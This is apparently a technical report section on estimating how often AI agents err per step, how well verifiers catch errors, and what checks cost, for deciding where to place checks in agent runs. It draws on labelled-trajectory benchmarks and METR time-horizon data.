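# Estimating error rates, detection probabilities and check costs for AI agent runs

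## The numbers that a model of check placement needs

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task in a series of steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line and reading the result of each action before choosing the next. One attempt at a task is a run. An early mistake can spoil the later work that depends on it, so developers and users add checks, such as a test suite, a second model that reads the work, or a person who looks at the screen. Checking after every step is expensive, but checking only at the end can mean redoing the whole task. Researchers have proposed mathematical models for choosing a point in between. The inputs to these models are how often the agent goes wrong, how well the check separates wrong work from right, and what the check costs. The models' practical value depends on how well users can estimate these numbers.

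In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) watched eight people supervise commercial agents on everyday tasks, including a travel task with hotels, flights, taxis and restaurants. In the travel task, the agent's log recorded a click on July 4 as the start date, while the screenshot showed July 9. If the agent then booked a hotel, a taxi and a table for the wrong week, those bookings would be useless even if it handled each step competently. A user who checked only at the end would have to find the wrong date, correct it and wait while the agent repeated the bookings. A user who checked right after the date step would have caught the error before anything depended on it. Returning to the last accepted state and redoing the steps after it is called a rollback.

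A step is one unit of agent work, usually a thought, an action and the environment's response. Sources define the unit differently, and the same agent can have very different error rates per click and per finished subtask. The fresh error rate, ε, is the probability that a step is wrong given that the run was correct up to that step. Statisticians call this conditional rate a hazard. Measuring it also requires a rule for what counts as wrong. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) counts a step as an error if it commits the agent to something (reading a file does not), is wrong on the evidence the agent had at the time, and leads the task away from a solution.

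A check is any test of a step or a sequence of steps, and a verifier is whatever performs it. The detection probability, d, also called recall or sensitivity, is the share of wrong items that the check rejects. The false-alarm rate, f, is the share of right items that it rejects. Both rates depend on the verifier and the kind of item, so a model that catches 80% of bad edits when it reads them one at a time may catch a different share when it reads ten together.

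The check cost, c, is the cost of one check divided by the cost of one agent step, so c = 4 means that a check costs as much as four steps. Cost can be measured in tokens, money or time. Overall spending is a poor guide to c. In the coding-agent experiments of *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026), verifying every step with three candidate actions raised total cost to 2.16 times the baseline, but that ratio combines the cost of running the verifier with the cost of generating the candidates and the savings from shorter runs.

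### A perfect check every k steps

*Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) works out the simplest placement model. Each step goes wrong with probability ε, independently of the others, and an error stays in the work until a check finds it. A perfect check follows each segment of k steps. If the check rejects the segment, the agent goes back to the last accepted state and redoes all k steps.

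One attempt at a segment costs k + c. It passes only if all k steps are right, which has probability (1−ε)^k, so the agent needs (1−ε)^(−k) attempts on average. Multiplying the two and dividing by k gives the expected cost of each step of finished work, in units of one bare step:

cost per step = (1 + c/k)(1−ε)^(−k)

The factor 1 + c/k falls as k grows, because one check covers more steps. The factor (1−ε)^(−k) grows exponentially, because a longer segment fails more often. To find the best compromise, write β = −ln(1−ε), take the logarithm of the cost and set its derivative with respect to k to zero. The result is the quadratic k² + ck = c/β, with the positive root

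k* = ½(√(c² + 4c/β) − c)

The logarithm of the cost is convex in k, so this is the only minimum, and the best whole number of steps is one of the two whole numbers on either side of k*.

Take ε = 0.03 and c = 4. Then β is about 0.0305 and k* about 9.6.

| Steps between checks | Steps and check, per step of one attempt | Average attempts | Cost per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.00 | 1.03 | 5.15 |
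| 5 | 1.80 | 1.16 | 2.10 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.36 | 1.90 |
| 20 | 1.20 | 1.84 | 2.21 |
| 50 | 1.08 | 4.59 | 4.95 |
| 100 | 1.04 | 21.03 | 21.87 |

A task of 100 steps thus costs about 190 step-costs with a check every ten steps, 515 with a check after each step, and nearly 2,190 with one check at the end. Almost all of the last figure comes from repeating the task, because an agent that errs on 3% of steps completes 100 steps without an error only about once in 21 tries.

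When ε and cε are both small, k* approaches √(c/ε). Here that rule gives 11.5, which is slightly too long because cε is as large as 0.12. Operators of large computers use a similar formula to decide how often to save the machine's state, so that a fault does not destroy a long computation. *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing* (2013) quotes J. W. Young's formula for the best period, √(2Cμ) + C, where C is the time to save a checkpoint and μ is the mean time between errors. Zhao and colleagues trace the extra factor of √2 to how much work a failure destroys. In Young's model a failure destroys half a period of work on average, whereas an agent's wrong step stays hidden until the next check, so the whole segment is lost.

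The square root also depends on a check costing the same however long the segment is. A verifier that has to read every step may have a cost proportional to k, in which case long segments save nothing on checking and the best interval is a single step. If a verifier costs a fixed v plus η for each step it reads, the formula for k* still holds with v/(1+η) in place of c. An estimate of c therefore has to separate the fixed cost from the cost per step.

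Assuming that errors are constant and independent is a strong assumption, and Zhao and colleagues prove a weaker result that does not need it. If the hazard stays between a lower and an upper bound at every step, whatever happened earlier, the expected cost lies between the formula's values at the two bounds. With c = 4, k = 10 and hazards anywhere from 2% to 5%, the expected cost is between 1.71 and 2.34 step-costs per step. The bounds must also hold after every rollback, which is the hardest condition to meet. An agent that has misread its instructions may repeat the same mistake on every retry, in which case redoing the segment does not help.

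If the error rate differs from step to step in a known way, evenly spaced checks are no longer the best plan. Zhou and colleagues compute the placement backwards from the end of the task, with a separate success probability for each step and separate times for confirming a result, diagnosing a fault and redoing work. Their rollback also wastes less work, because the user locates the first mistake and the agent resumes from there. In a five-step example with success probabilities of 0.7, 0.7, 0.9, 0.85 and 0.85 and equal unit times, the best plan after an accepted first step is to check after steps 2, 3 and 5. In a trial with 48 participants, placing checks according to this model cut completion time by 13.54% compared with confirmation at the end. However, the experimenters knew the error rate because they had fixed the agent's accuracy in a simulated environment, and anyone using a real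 agent would have to estimate it.

### When the check itself errs

Now let the check follow every step and make mistakes, and let the agent retry until the check accepts. On any one attempt, the step is right and accepted with probability (1−ε)(1−f), and wrong and accepted with probability ε(1−d). All other attempts end in rejection and a retry. The odds that an accepted step is wrong are the ratio of the two:

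ε/(1−ε) × (1−d)/(1−f)

With an error rate ε = 0.05, a detection probability d = 0.8 and a false-alarm rate f = 0.1, 85.5% of attempts are correct and pass the check, and 1.0% are wrong and pass. The agent needs 1/0.865, or 1.16, attempts per accepted step, and 1.2% of accepted steps are wrong instead of 5%. Over 20 steps, the chance of at least one surviving error falls from 64% to 21%. In this range, d largely determines how many errors survive, and f mostly adds retries. With no false alarms, 1.0% of accepted steps would be wrong, and the agent would need 1.04 attempts per accepted step.

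Precision, the share of rejected items that are truly wrong, is hard to carry from one setting to another because it depends on how common errors are. The check rejects 4.0% of attempts correctly and 9.5% by mistake, so its precision is 30%. For an agent with ε = 0.2, the same check would have a precision of 67%, although the verifier is no better. A published precision is therefore of little use for placement unless its source also reports the base rate, the share of wrong items in the set.

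Repeating the check multiplies the odds of error by (1−d)/(1−f) again, which lowers them as long as d exceeds f. Requiring two checks to accept would bring the residual error in the example to about 0.26%, at 1.30 attempts per step. This assumes that the checks err independently on a given item. A verifier that misses a particular kind of bug will tend to miss it again on a second reading, and Zhao and colleagues show that the odds then need not fall by the same factor with each check. Values of d and f averaged over many items don't show whether a verifier repeats its mistakes in this way.

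Imperfect checks also undermine the placement formula. With ε = 0.03 and a check every ten steps, as before, a fresh segment contains an error 26% of the time. If the segment check has d = 0.8 and f = 0.1, about 7% of accepted segments are still wrong, and a finished task of 100 steps contains an error in 53% of cases. The figure of 1.90 step-costs assumed a perfect check, which ensured a correct result.

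Combining a fallible, low-cost check with a reliable, higher-cost one can cost less than using either alone. Zhao and colleagues give an example with 1,020 steps and ε = 0.05. In units of the cost of one step, a step check with d = 0.99 and f = 0.05 costs 0.2, and a perfect segment check costs 2. Used alone, the segment check works best about every five steps, for a total cost of 1.81 per step. Running two step checks on every step costs 1.63 per step and holds the risk of a wrong result to 5%. Running one step check on every step and the perfect check every 51 steps costs 1.41 per step and leaves no errors.

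### Four rates that are easy to confuse

Studies of agents publish many percentages that resemble ε. We can compare them on the same runs using the step labels from Rahman and colleagues, which cover 565 software engineering runs and 1,851 terminal-based computer-use runs.

| Quantity | Software engineering | Computer use |
|---|---|---|
| Steps that are wrong directly after a correct step (near to ε) | 3.0% | 5.3% |
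| Share of all steps that are wrong | 4.3% | 10.9% |
| Runs that contain a mistake | 46% | 45% |
| Runs that fail | about 25% | about 63% |

These failure rates are calculated from the rounded shares that Rahman and colleagues report for recovery and for solved runs with a mistake, so they are accurate to within one or two percentage points.

Even the top row only approximates ε, because it includes steps from runs that have already gone wrong. If a run goes wrong at step 5 and step 6 looks correct in itself, step 7 counts as following a correct step, although the run as a whole is no longer sound. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) defines step accuracy in a similarly loose way, scoring each update whether or not the state before it was right. This matters in practice because errors make further errors more likely. After a wrong step, the next one is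 wrong 40.4% of the time in the software runs and 58.1% in the computer-use runs. Sinha and colleagues also found, in a controlled task, that models err more when their context contains their own earlier errors, though models that reason at length before answering did not show the effect.

This clustering is why the share of wrong steps exceeds the fresh error rate. Anand and Singh (2026), in *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation*, separate the two in a model of a serial chain. Each item is newly wrong with probability g. Otherwise it inherits any error in its input, unless a check catches that error, which happens with probability ρ. In the long run the share of wrong items settles at g/(g + ρ − gρ), which is 100% for any positive g if checks catch nothing and g if they catch everything. Anand and Singh tested the formula in simulations, but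 it also fits the labelled runs rather well. If every return from a wrong step to a correct one counts as a catch, the formula gives 4.8% for software and 11.2% for computer use, against measured shares of 4.3% and 10.9%. So the share of wrong steps depends on how fast errors get repaired as well as on how often the agent makes them. Entering 10.9% instead of 5.3% in the placement formula, with c = 4, would lead to a check about every four steps instead of every seven.

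The chance that a run contains a mistake grows with its length. If every step has the same error rate ε, the chance over n steps is 1 − (1−ε)^n, which passes one half at 23 steps when ε = 0.03. The labelled runs average about 30 steps in software and 31 in computer use. At constant error rates of 3.0% in software and 5.3% in computer use, 60% of the software runs and 82% of the computer-use runs would contain a mistake, but fewer than half do. Uneven run lengths explain part of the gap. The rest probably comes from errors that cluster in hard or already broken runs, in which case 5.3% overstates the fresh error rate of a typical computer-use run.

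A run can contain a mistake and still solve the task, or fail without an identifiable mistake. Software and computer-use runs are about equally likely to contain a mistake, but their failure rates are very different, mainly because agents recover from mistakes more often in software. They recovered in 72% of flawed software runs, where failing tests expose errors and passing tests confirm the repair, and in 19% of flawed computer-use runs. Across all 2,518 runs in the study, which include some in science, 343 succeeded despite a mistake and 588 failed with no single step to blame. A model that equates failure with "at least one wrong step" misclassifies both groups.

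### Which evidence supplies which number

Human labels on individual steps measure ε most directly, and they also show how errors cluster and how often runs recover. Success rates at different task lengths are far cheaper to collect, but they yield only an average error rate per unit of length. A low error rate with little recovery can also produce the same success rates as a higher error rate with more recovery. On tasks with known answers, such as long chains of arithmetic, a program can grade every step, so experimenters can measure ε, d and f together. Zhao and colleagues calibrated OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra this way before forecasting its checking costs.

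Elsewhere, d and f are estimated by running a verifier on work that already has trusted labels, using the wrong items for d and the right items for f. If no label is certain, patterns of agreement among several imperfect judges can still constrain the error rate and the judges' own d and f, provided that their mistakes are not too strongly correlated. Only c can be measured without judging whether the work is correct, because it can be read from token counts, clocks and invoices.

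These sources can also be combined. Zhou and colleagues suggest starting with an estimate of each step's success probability based on benchmark accuracy, expressed as a Beta distribution (a standard way to represent uncertainty about a proportion), and then adding the agent's successes and failures in the user's own environment. They leave open how much weight the benchmark should keep relative to the new observations.

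## Error rates from human labels on each step

Step labels are the most direct evidence about ε. Annotators read the record of a run from the beginning and mark each step as right or wrong. They judge what the agent thought and did, not how the environment responded, and use only the information the agent had at the time. For example, opening a web address that turns out to be dead is not a mistake, but opening it repeatedly usually is. The work is slow, even with help from language models. In *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) had seven experts label 2,790 runs of research agents. Each expert spent more than 300 hours, even though language models had already proposed candidate errors.

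### From labels to a rate

Suppose annotators have labelled three runs. Run A has 20 steps, and steps 8, 9, 10 and 15 are wrong. Run B has 30 steps and no mistakes. Run C has 12 steps, and only the last is wrong. ε covers only the steps that the agent takes while the run is still correct. There are 8 + 30 + 12 = 50 such steps, and two of them are wrong, step 8 of run A and step 12 of run C, so the estimate of ε is 2/50, or 4%. The error rate over all 62 steps is higher, at 5/62 or 8.1%, because it also includes the 12 steps after run A's first mistake, three of which are wrong.

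In general, let D be the number of runs that contain a mistake. Let N be the number of steps at risk, which includes every step up to and including the first mistake in those runs, and every step of the runs without a mistake. The estimate is

ε = D/N

If ε is constant, D/N is also the maximum-likelihood estimate. A run whose first mistake comes at step m has probability (1−ε)^(m−1) × ε, and a run of T steps without a mistake has probability (1−ε)^T. The product of these probabilities over all runs is ε^D × (1−ε)^(N−D), which is largest at ε = D/N.

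Statisticians call a run like B censored because it ended before the event of interest happened. Such runs have to stay in the count; without run B, the estimate would be 2/20, or 10%. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) applies the same method to a different event, the step at which an agent first makes a claim that ends the episode, and treats an agent that has made no claim by step 20 as censored. It also fits a logistic regression of the hazard on the step number and the experimental conditions. A similar regression on first mistakes would show whether ε differs between early and late steps or between kinds of task. Without a regression, the hazard at step t is the number of first mistakes at that step divided by the number of runs that reached it without one.

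Treating mistake-free runs as censored assumes that the end of a run is unrelated to the mistake the agent would have made next. An agent that gives up as soon as a task becomes difficult breaks this assumption. Its runs end just before the steps on which it would probably have failed, so the estimate of ε is too low.

### The TRAVERSE labels

The most complete step labels come from Rahman and colleagues, who analysed 2,518 runs and released TRAVERSE, a benchmark of 1,423 labelled runs. The analysed runs cover software tasks, computer use and 102 analyses of biological data. Annotators marked only the first mistake in the biology runs, so the step-by-step rates cover only software and computer use. The agents in those two domains ran on models from 2025, such as Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5, and current agents may have quite different rates.

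Two annotators independently looked for the first mistake in each run, using the definition of an error given earlier. A third settled disagreements, and the researchers discarded the few runs that remained unresolved. They measured agreement with Cohen's κ, which is 0 when annotators agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. κ was 0.77 for whether a run contained a mistake and 0.73 for which step contained the first one.

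Let a be the probability that a step is wrong after a correct step (3.0% in software and 5.3% in computer use), and b the probability that it is wrong after a wrong one (40.4% and 58.1%). If these two numbers described a run completely, the run would be a chain with two states, and the share of wrong steps, w, would settle at the value that reproduces itself from one step to the next:

w = (1−w)a + wb, so w = a/(1 + a − b)

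This gives 4.8% for software and 11.2% for computer use, the same as Anand and Singh's formula above. The long-run share of wrong steps is therefore 1/(1 + a − b) times a, or about 1.6 times a in software and 2.1 times a in computer use. In this chain, a stretch of wrong steps lasts 1/(1−b) steps on average, or 1.7 in software and 2.4 in computer use.

Using a in place of ε removes only part of the overstatement, because a also includes steps from runs that have already gone wrong. Counting only first mistakes avoids this. The TRAVERSE benchmark contains 306 software runs with a mistake, the first at about the 19th step on average, and 294 mistake-free runs with 10,512 steps in total. That gives 306 first mistakes in about 16,300 steps at risk, or 1.9%. In computer use, there are 541 first mistakes, at about the 13th step on average, and 5,602 steps in mistake-free runs, which gives 4.2%.

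These figures need one more correction. Rahman and colleagues selected runs for the benchmark so that it would have enough correct and incorrect ones to test verifiers. As a result, 75% of its computer-use runs contain a mistake, compared with 45% of the runs that they had collected. If p is the share of runs with a mistake before any selection, m the average step of the first mistake and T the average length of a mistake-free run, then

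ε = p/(pm + (1−p)T)

Using the shares from the collected runs (46% in software and 45% in computer use) lowers the estimates to about 1.6% and 1.9%. These estimates are rough because the formula assumes that flawed and clean runs in the benchmark resemble those in the larger collection. The software estimate is less certain because the benchmark contains 600 software runs, while the analysed collection contains only 565.

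Even so, both estimates are well below the error rates of 3.0% and 5.3% after a correct step. The gap comes from runs that have already gone wrong. The collected computer-use runs that contain a mistake have 7.5 wrong steps on average, and in the benchmark about 21 steps follow the first mistake. Together, these figures imply that about 30% of the steps after the first mistake are wrong. The same calculation for software gives about 20%. The two-state chain predicts only 16% and 11% because it assumes that one correct step returns the agent to its original error rate, but in the labelled runs the effect of a mistake lasts much longer.

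The choice between these rates affects how far apart the checks should be. With a check cost of c = 4, the agent should be checked about every seven steps if the fresh error rate is 5.3%, and about every twelve if the rate is 1.9%. The lower rate fits the placement model better because in that model the agent returns to a state that a check has accepted.

The estimate changes little when labelers disagree about where the first mistake is. Moving every first mistake three steps later would lower the computer-use figure only from 1.9% to 1.8%, because most steps at risk belong to runs without a mistake. Disagreement about whether a run contains a mistake affects the estimate more, because it changes the numerator. A later section covers how to correct for faulty labels.

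A larger uncertainty comes from the 588 failed runs, about 43% of all failures, in which several weak decisions together caused the failure rather than any single step. The estimates above count these runs as free of mistakes, which is reasonable if ε is the rate of identifiable errors. But a careful verifier might have objected to one of the weak decisions. If each of these runs contained one hidden mistake, at the position typical of other flawed runs, ε would be about 2.3% in software and 3.9% in computer use.

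| Way of counting | Software engineering | Computer use |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all steps that are wrong | 4.3% | 10.9% |
| Wrong steps directly after a correct step | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| First mistakes per step at risk, in the benchmark | 1.9% | 4.2% |
| First mistakes per step at risk, reweighted to the collected runs | 1.6% | 1.9% |
| As above, with a hidden mistake in every diffuse failure | 2.3% | 3.9% |

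The last three rows are calculations from the published totals. For computer use, the reweighted estimates differ by a factor of two depending on whether hidden mistakes count as errors. Labelling more runs under the same rules would not remove this difference.

The hazard may also change during a run. If it were constant, the median first mistake would come slightly before the middle of the flawed runs. In computer use, it comes at about step 8, and the median flawed run has 24 steps, so first mistakes tend to come early. In software, it comes at about step 15 of 23, which is rather late. A single ε averages over these differences, but a plan with unevenly spaced checks could use them.

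### Recovery and delay

By the recovery rates given earlier, 28% of flawed software runs and 81% of flawed computer-use runs never solve the task. Multiplying ε by these shares gives a rough rate of mistakes that end in failure, about 0.5% per step in software and 1.6% in computer use. The two kinds of agent make new mistakes at similar rates, but a mistake in computer use is about three times as likely to end in failure.

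Agents in the runs that Rahman and colleagues studied recovered from mistakes about as often whether or not they noticed them. In software, agents recovered in 76% of cases whether or not their later reasoning acknowledged the error. In computer use, they recovered in 18% of cases when they noticed the error and 16% when they did not. Language models judged whether the agents had noticed, so these figures are less reliable than the overall recovery rates. They suggest that an agent's admission of error is a poor substitute for testing its work.

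Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Failure as a Process*, labelled when errors occurred in 1,794 runs on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, using seven models and three agent frameworks. They marked three points in each failed run: the error that decided the outcome, the point after which the agent never got back on course, and the first visible sign of trouble. Half of the failed runs had made the deciding error by step 7 and passed the point of no return by about step 12, while the first visible sign came at about step 16. In one run, the agent tried to change into a project's folder at step 2, the command failed without a message, and the agent built a website in the wrong place. An error message appeared only at step 23, when the agent tried to save its work to the project. A check that waits for an error message would have come too late to save most of that work.

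The same labels show that successful repairs took a median of five steps, and failed attempts took twelve. The placement model in the previous section assumes that errors stay in the work until a check finds them. In domains where agents often recover from their own errors, the model therefore overstates how much work an unchecked error causes to be repeated, but it also leaves out the steps agents take to repair errors.

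### What annotators count as an error

Different definitions of an error produce very different rates on similar tasks. Zhao, Li and colleagues found at least one error in 71% of successful terminal runs. In the data of Rahman and colleagues, only 23% of solved terminal runs contain one, although the data come from the same benchmark and partly from the same models and frameworks. Over 30 steps, these shares would correspond to constant error rates of about 4.0% and 0.9% per step. The most likely reason is that Rahman and colleagues count a mistake only if it leads away from any path to a solution. Many slips that an agent quickly corrects don't meet that condition, but Zhao, Li and colleagues still count them as "problematic steps" under their looser definition.

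In *TRAJDEBUG* (Qi, Yin and colleagues, 2026), three annotators marked every local error in 50 failed runs and found 381, or 7.6 per run. Each run had one critical error, which the researchers define as the earliest error whose correction could have turned the failure into a success. Of the other 331 errors, the agents later repaired 62%, and 7% went unrepaired but had no effect. In one harmless case, an agent miscounted four search results as two but never used the number.

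A critical error is therefore not always the first mistake. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) used Who&When, a set of 184 failed runs in which human annotators had marked one decisive step per run. They had a language model trace the fault in 88 of the runs back to its origin, and in 37 of those it placed the origin before the decisive step. The model may have misjudged some of these cases, but the origin and the decisive step can also be different steps. For example, a wrong assumption at step 3 may do no damage until the agent acts on it at step 10, and correcting step 10 would have been enough to save the run. Using decisive steps in place of first mistakes makes runs look correct for longer than they were, which lowers the estimate of ε.

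Annotators who know how a run ended may also label the same step differently depending on the outcome. For *CodeTracer* (2026), which supplied part of the data for TRAVERSE, Li, Yao and colleagues traced each failed run back from the failing test to the earliest decision behind it. In successful runs, they looked for redundant steps and attempts that the agent later reversed. A bad edit could thus be labeled an error in a failed run but trial and error in a successful one. Rahman and colleagues checked and standardized the labels before using them, and their own rule against hindsight should reduce the problem.

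For check placement, the best definition of an error depends on the verifier. If the verifier rejects every bad edit, including those the agent would have fixed two steps later, ε has to include them all, because each one can trigger a rollback. If the verifier is a test suite that runs at the end of a segment, errors the agent has repaired by then do not matter. The rates d and f have to refer to the same kind of error as ε, or the placement formula will combine rates for different events.

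### Labels that spread to later steps

In *AgentProcessBench*, Fan, Ye and colleagues (2026) labelled 8,509 steps in 1,000 runs by tool-using agents. The tasks come from four older benchmarks: HotpotQA (questions that combine facts from several articles), GAIA (research on the web and in files), BFCL (sequences of function calls) and τ²-Bench (conversations with customers under a company's rules). Five models each attempted the same 200 tasks, and the researchers kept every run, whether or not it succeeded.

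The annotators labelled each step correct, neutral or incorrect. A neutral step is reasonable but brings little or no progress, such as an unsuccessful search or a restatement of the plan. This label keeps ordinary exploration out of the error count. Between 3% and 10% of steps received it, depending on the benchmark and the outcome. An estimate of ε from these data should count neutral steps as steps at risk, since the run is still sound after them. Treating them as errors would place many first mistakes earlier in the run and raise the estimate.

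Another rule affects the shares much more. Once an agent makes a mistake, the annotators also mark every later step that depends on it as incorrect, until the agent corrects the mistake or moves on to an unrelated part of the task. Suppose an agent misreads a customer's booking at step 5 of 16 and handles the rest of the conversation competently based on that misreading. The annotators would mark 12 of the 16 steps as incorrect, although only one would be wrong if each step were judged separately.

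| Tasks | Wrong steps, failed runs | Wrong steps, successful runs | Average steps, failed runs | Average steps, successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 64.6% | 14.0% | 5.2 | 2.7 |
| GAIA | 62.6% | 12.4% | 7.8 | 4.0 |
| BFCL | 31.9% | 3.8% | 9.6 | 11.5 |
| τ²-Bench | 48.0% | 8.0% | 15.8 | 12.6 |

About a third of all steps are wrong by this count, far more than in TRAVERSE. Using that share as ε in the placement formula would put a check after almost every step, but the fresh error rate may be quite low. In τ²-Bench, an average run has 14 steps and about 30% of steps are wrong. If agents never corrected a mistake, a constant ε of only 5% would produce that share, because each early mistake would make every later step count as wrong. Agents do correct some mistakes, so the true rate could be somewhat higher, but the share of wrong steps is still a poor guide to ε under this rule.

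The rule also produces a misleading comparison between models. Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, the smallest of the five, solved the fewest tasks but had a relatively high share of correct steps. Fan and colleagues found that it tended to stop early on difficult tasks, before many further errors could accumulate. For example, if two agents both make their first mistake at step 5 and the weaker one stops there, 80% of its steps are correct. If the stronger one continues for ten more steps on the same wrong basis, only 27% of its steps are correct. Counting only first mistakes gives both agents the same error rate, one mistake in five steps at risk. This method doesn't correct the comparison if the weaker agent stops before making its mistake, which is the informative censoring described above.

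First errors also came at different points in the four benchmarks. In HotpotQA and GAIA, many came at the first step, often because the agent made an invalid tool call or had no workable plan for its search. In τ²-Bench they came later, when agents broke a rule or misunderstood a new request. A constant ε would describe the question-answering tasks especially poorly. An agent that usually fails at the start or not at all needs an early check, and later checks at equal intervals would add little.

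The annotators agreed on 89.1% of steps (κ = 0.767). They could see labels from three language models, which might have influenced them. To test this, the researchers had a separate group relabel 100 runs without these suggestions, and the new labels matched the original ones on 84.1% of steps. The difference of five percentage points could mean either that the suggestions had some influence on the original annotators or that labeling is harder without them. Rahman and colleagues also showed their annotators model suggestions.

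### Rates by stage of work

Wang, Feng and colleagues labelled 2,790 runs of agents that search for information, weigh it and write an answer. They ran 465 tasks with three models and two agent frameworks. The raw logs were long and differed between frameworks, so the researchers divided each run into spans. A span covers all the actions that serve one local goal, such as finding a source or comparing two candidates. It can include several searches and retries, so an error rate per span is not comparable with a rate per step.

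The annotators found errors in 97.3% of failed runs, 36.9% of successful ones, and 67.7% of runs overall. The researchers then drew on the complete set to build TELBench, a benchmark of 1,000 runs averaging 12 spans each. If runs in the complete set are about as long, a constant fresh error rate of 9% per span would produce errors in 67.7% of them. That would be the right order of magnitude for ε with one check per span, but far too high for an agent that the user checks after a set number of individual actions.

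The error rate also varied with the kind of work. The annotators marked only 2.9% of retrieval spans as wrong, although retrieval was the most common activity. They marked as wrong 60.5% of the spans in which the agent chose between candidates or committed to an answer, and 51.8% of those in which it wrote up the final answer. This suggests that users should place checks before the agent commits to a candidate, and that they have little reason to check each search.

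However, these shares do not measure how often agents make new errors, because a span also counts as an error if it relies on an earlier mistake or repeats it. In one run, an agent had to identify a snooker match from clues about the players and the referee. It settled on the final of the 2021 UK Championship before testing all the clues, then used the year the winner turned professional to satisfy a clue about the loser. The annotators marked four of the eight spans as errors, including the final answer, but the problem began in the first span. A check just before the final answer would have found the error, but only after the agent had done all its work on the wrong match. To decide which stages to check, users would need the number of first errors in each stage, divided by the number of spans in that stage that the agent reached without an earlier error.

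### Labelled runs that cannot give ε

Many data sets with step labels contain only failed runs, because they are built to test whether a verifier can locate an error. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) uses three such benchmarks, including Who&When and CORRECT-Error (2,226 failed runs). Every run in the three benchmarks has exactly one decisive step. Qi and colleagues built TrajErrBench, which has 486 failed runs with one critical error each. Of these, 400 come from τ²-Bench and average 29 steps, and 86 are runs on long software tasks and average 120 steps.

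These sets leave out every run without a mistake, and those runs contain most of the steps at risk. The estimate D/N then reduces to one divided by the average position of the first mistake. Dropping the mistake-free runs from the TRAVERSE benchmark raises the earlier estimates of ε from 1.6% to 5.3% in software and from 1.9% to 7.5% in computer use.

A known correction can't remove this bias, because the estimate barely depends on ε when mistakes are very rare. The few mistakes that occur are then spread almost evenly over the steps of a run. In runs of 31 steps, the average first mistake comes at about step 16, and the estimate is about 6%, whether the agent errs once in a thousand steps or once in a million. The exact distribution of positions does, in theory, contain some information about ε, since a higher rate makes first mistakes come earlier. But raising ε from 0.1% to 1.9% moves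 the average first mistake by only about a step and a half, and a slight change in the chance of a mistake per step during the run could easily cause a shift of that size. Failed runs can show at which steps or in which activities mistakes tend to begin, but estimating ε requires a set that includes the runs without mistakes.

Requiring exactly one decisive step in every failed run also forces annotators to pick a step in runs that may not have one. Wang, Wen and colleagues searched the logs of the 58 hand-built runs in Who&When and found that 26 ended when a model provider's content filter stopped the agent in charge. The surrounding software then issued a final answer that no agent had written. An operator may want to count these breakdowns, but they belong in a separate failure rate because a check on the agent's reasoning can't prevent them.

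Planted errors have a different defect, which is that their rate and positions don't depend on an agent's own ε. For TrajBench, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TrajAD*, took successful runs, altered one step in each and had a language model continue from there. The alterations included faulty reasoning, wrong tool calls, pointless detours and failure to stop when the task was finished or impossible. The researchers chose which step to alter, so they knew its position without labelling, and a human review of 500 runs agreed with the recorded position in 94.5% of cases. Pairing each altered run with its original produced 63,484 runs, exactly half of them with an error. The set is useful for measuring how well verifiers detect such errors, but the researchers set its error rate and favoured steps in the middle of a run when placing the errors.

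A data set built from natural runs of both kinds can still give misleading error rates if its makers select the runs by outcome. TELBench contains only runs with at least one error, although 32% of the runs that Wang, Feng and colleagues labelled had none. Balancing the data set distorts the rates less, and the formula above can correct for it if the makers publish the share of flawed runs before selection. If they also selected runs by length or by how clear the error was, the correction needs a separate weight for each type of run, and the counts for calculating those weights are often missing.

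Before any steps were labelled, Li and colleagues cut their 7,936 runs to 5,284 by removing 1,425 that had timed out and others that had incomplete logs or a broken environment. They then dropped 1,958 successful runs of fewer than ten steps, because such runs reveal little about failure. If none of these short runs contained a mistake and the remaining runs resembled the collected TRAVERSE runs, restoring the short runs would reduce the share of runs with a mistake from about 45% to 28%. The fresh error rate would fall by less than a fifth, because the short runs contribute few steps. The runs that timed out probably included many in which the agent was stuck after a mistake, and leaving them out would make the estimate of ε too low.

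## Error rates from success at different task lengths

A benchmark can record whether an agent solved a task even if nobody reads the agent's steps. If the agent solves nearly all five-minute tasks but only half of the two-hour ones, the difference gives some indication of how often it fails per unit of work. The best-known data of this kind come from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. Converting these data into an error rate per step requires several assumptions, some of which are probably false.

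### How METR builds its success curves

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (METR, 2025) defines the length of a task as the time a skilled person typically needs to complete it, not the time the agent takes. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity to attempt most of the tasks and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. A task that took one person one hour and another four hours therefore counts as two hours long. Tasks without reliable human times get an estimate, usually from an expert. The agent attempts each task several times, typically six or eight, and a program scores each attempt as a success or a failure.

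METR then fits a curve for each model:

p(t) = 1/(1 + (t/T50)^β)

Here p(t) is the chance of success on a task of t human minutes, and T50 is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time. The slope β sets how quickly success falls with length. Plotted against the logarithm of t, p(t) is an S-shaped logistic curve. With β = 0.87, each doubling of the length multiplies the odds of success by 0.55 (lowering the log-odds by 0.6), so the agent succeeds 35% of the time at twice T50.

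On the same curve, the 80% horizon is T50 × (1/4)^(1/β), about a fifth of T50 at this slope. In a March note, METR (2026) compared many versions of the fit by leaving out one family of similar tasks at a time and predicting the results on that family. A version with one slope for all models predicted best, and its horizons for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 imply a slope of about 0.58 per doubling. The comparisons below therefore use 0.6.

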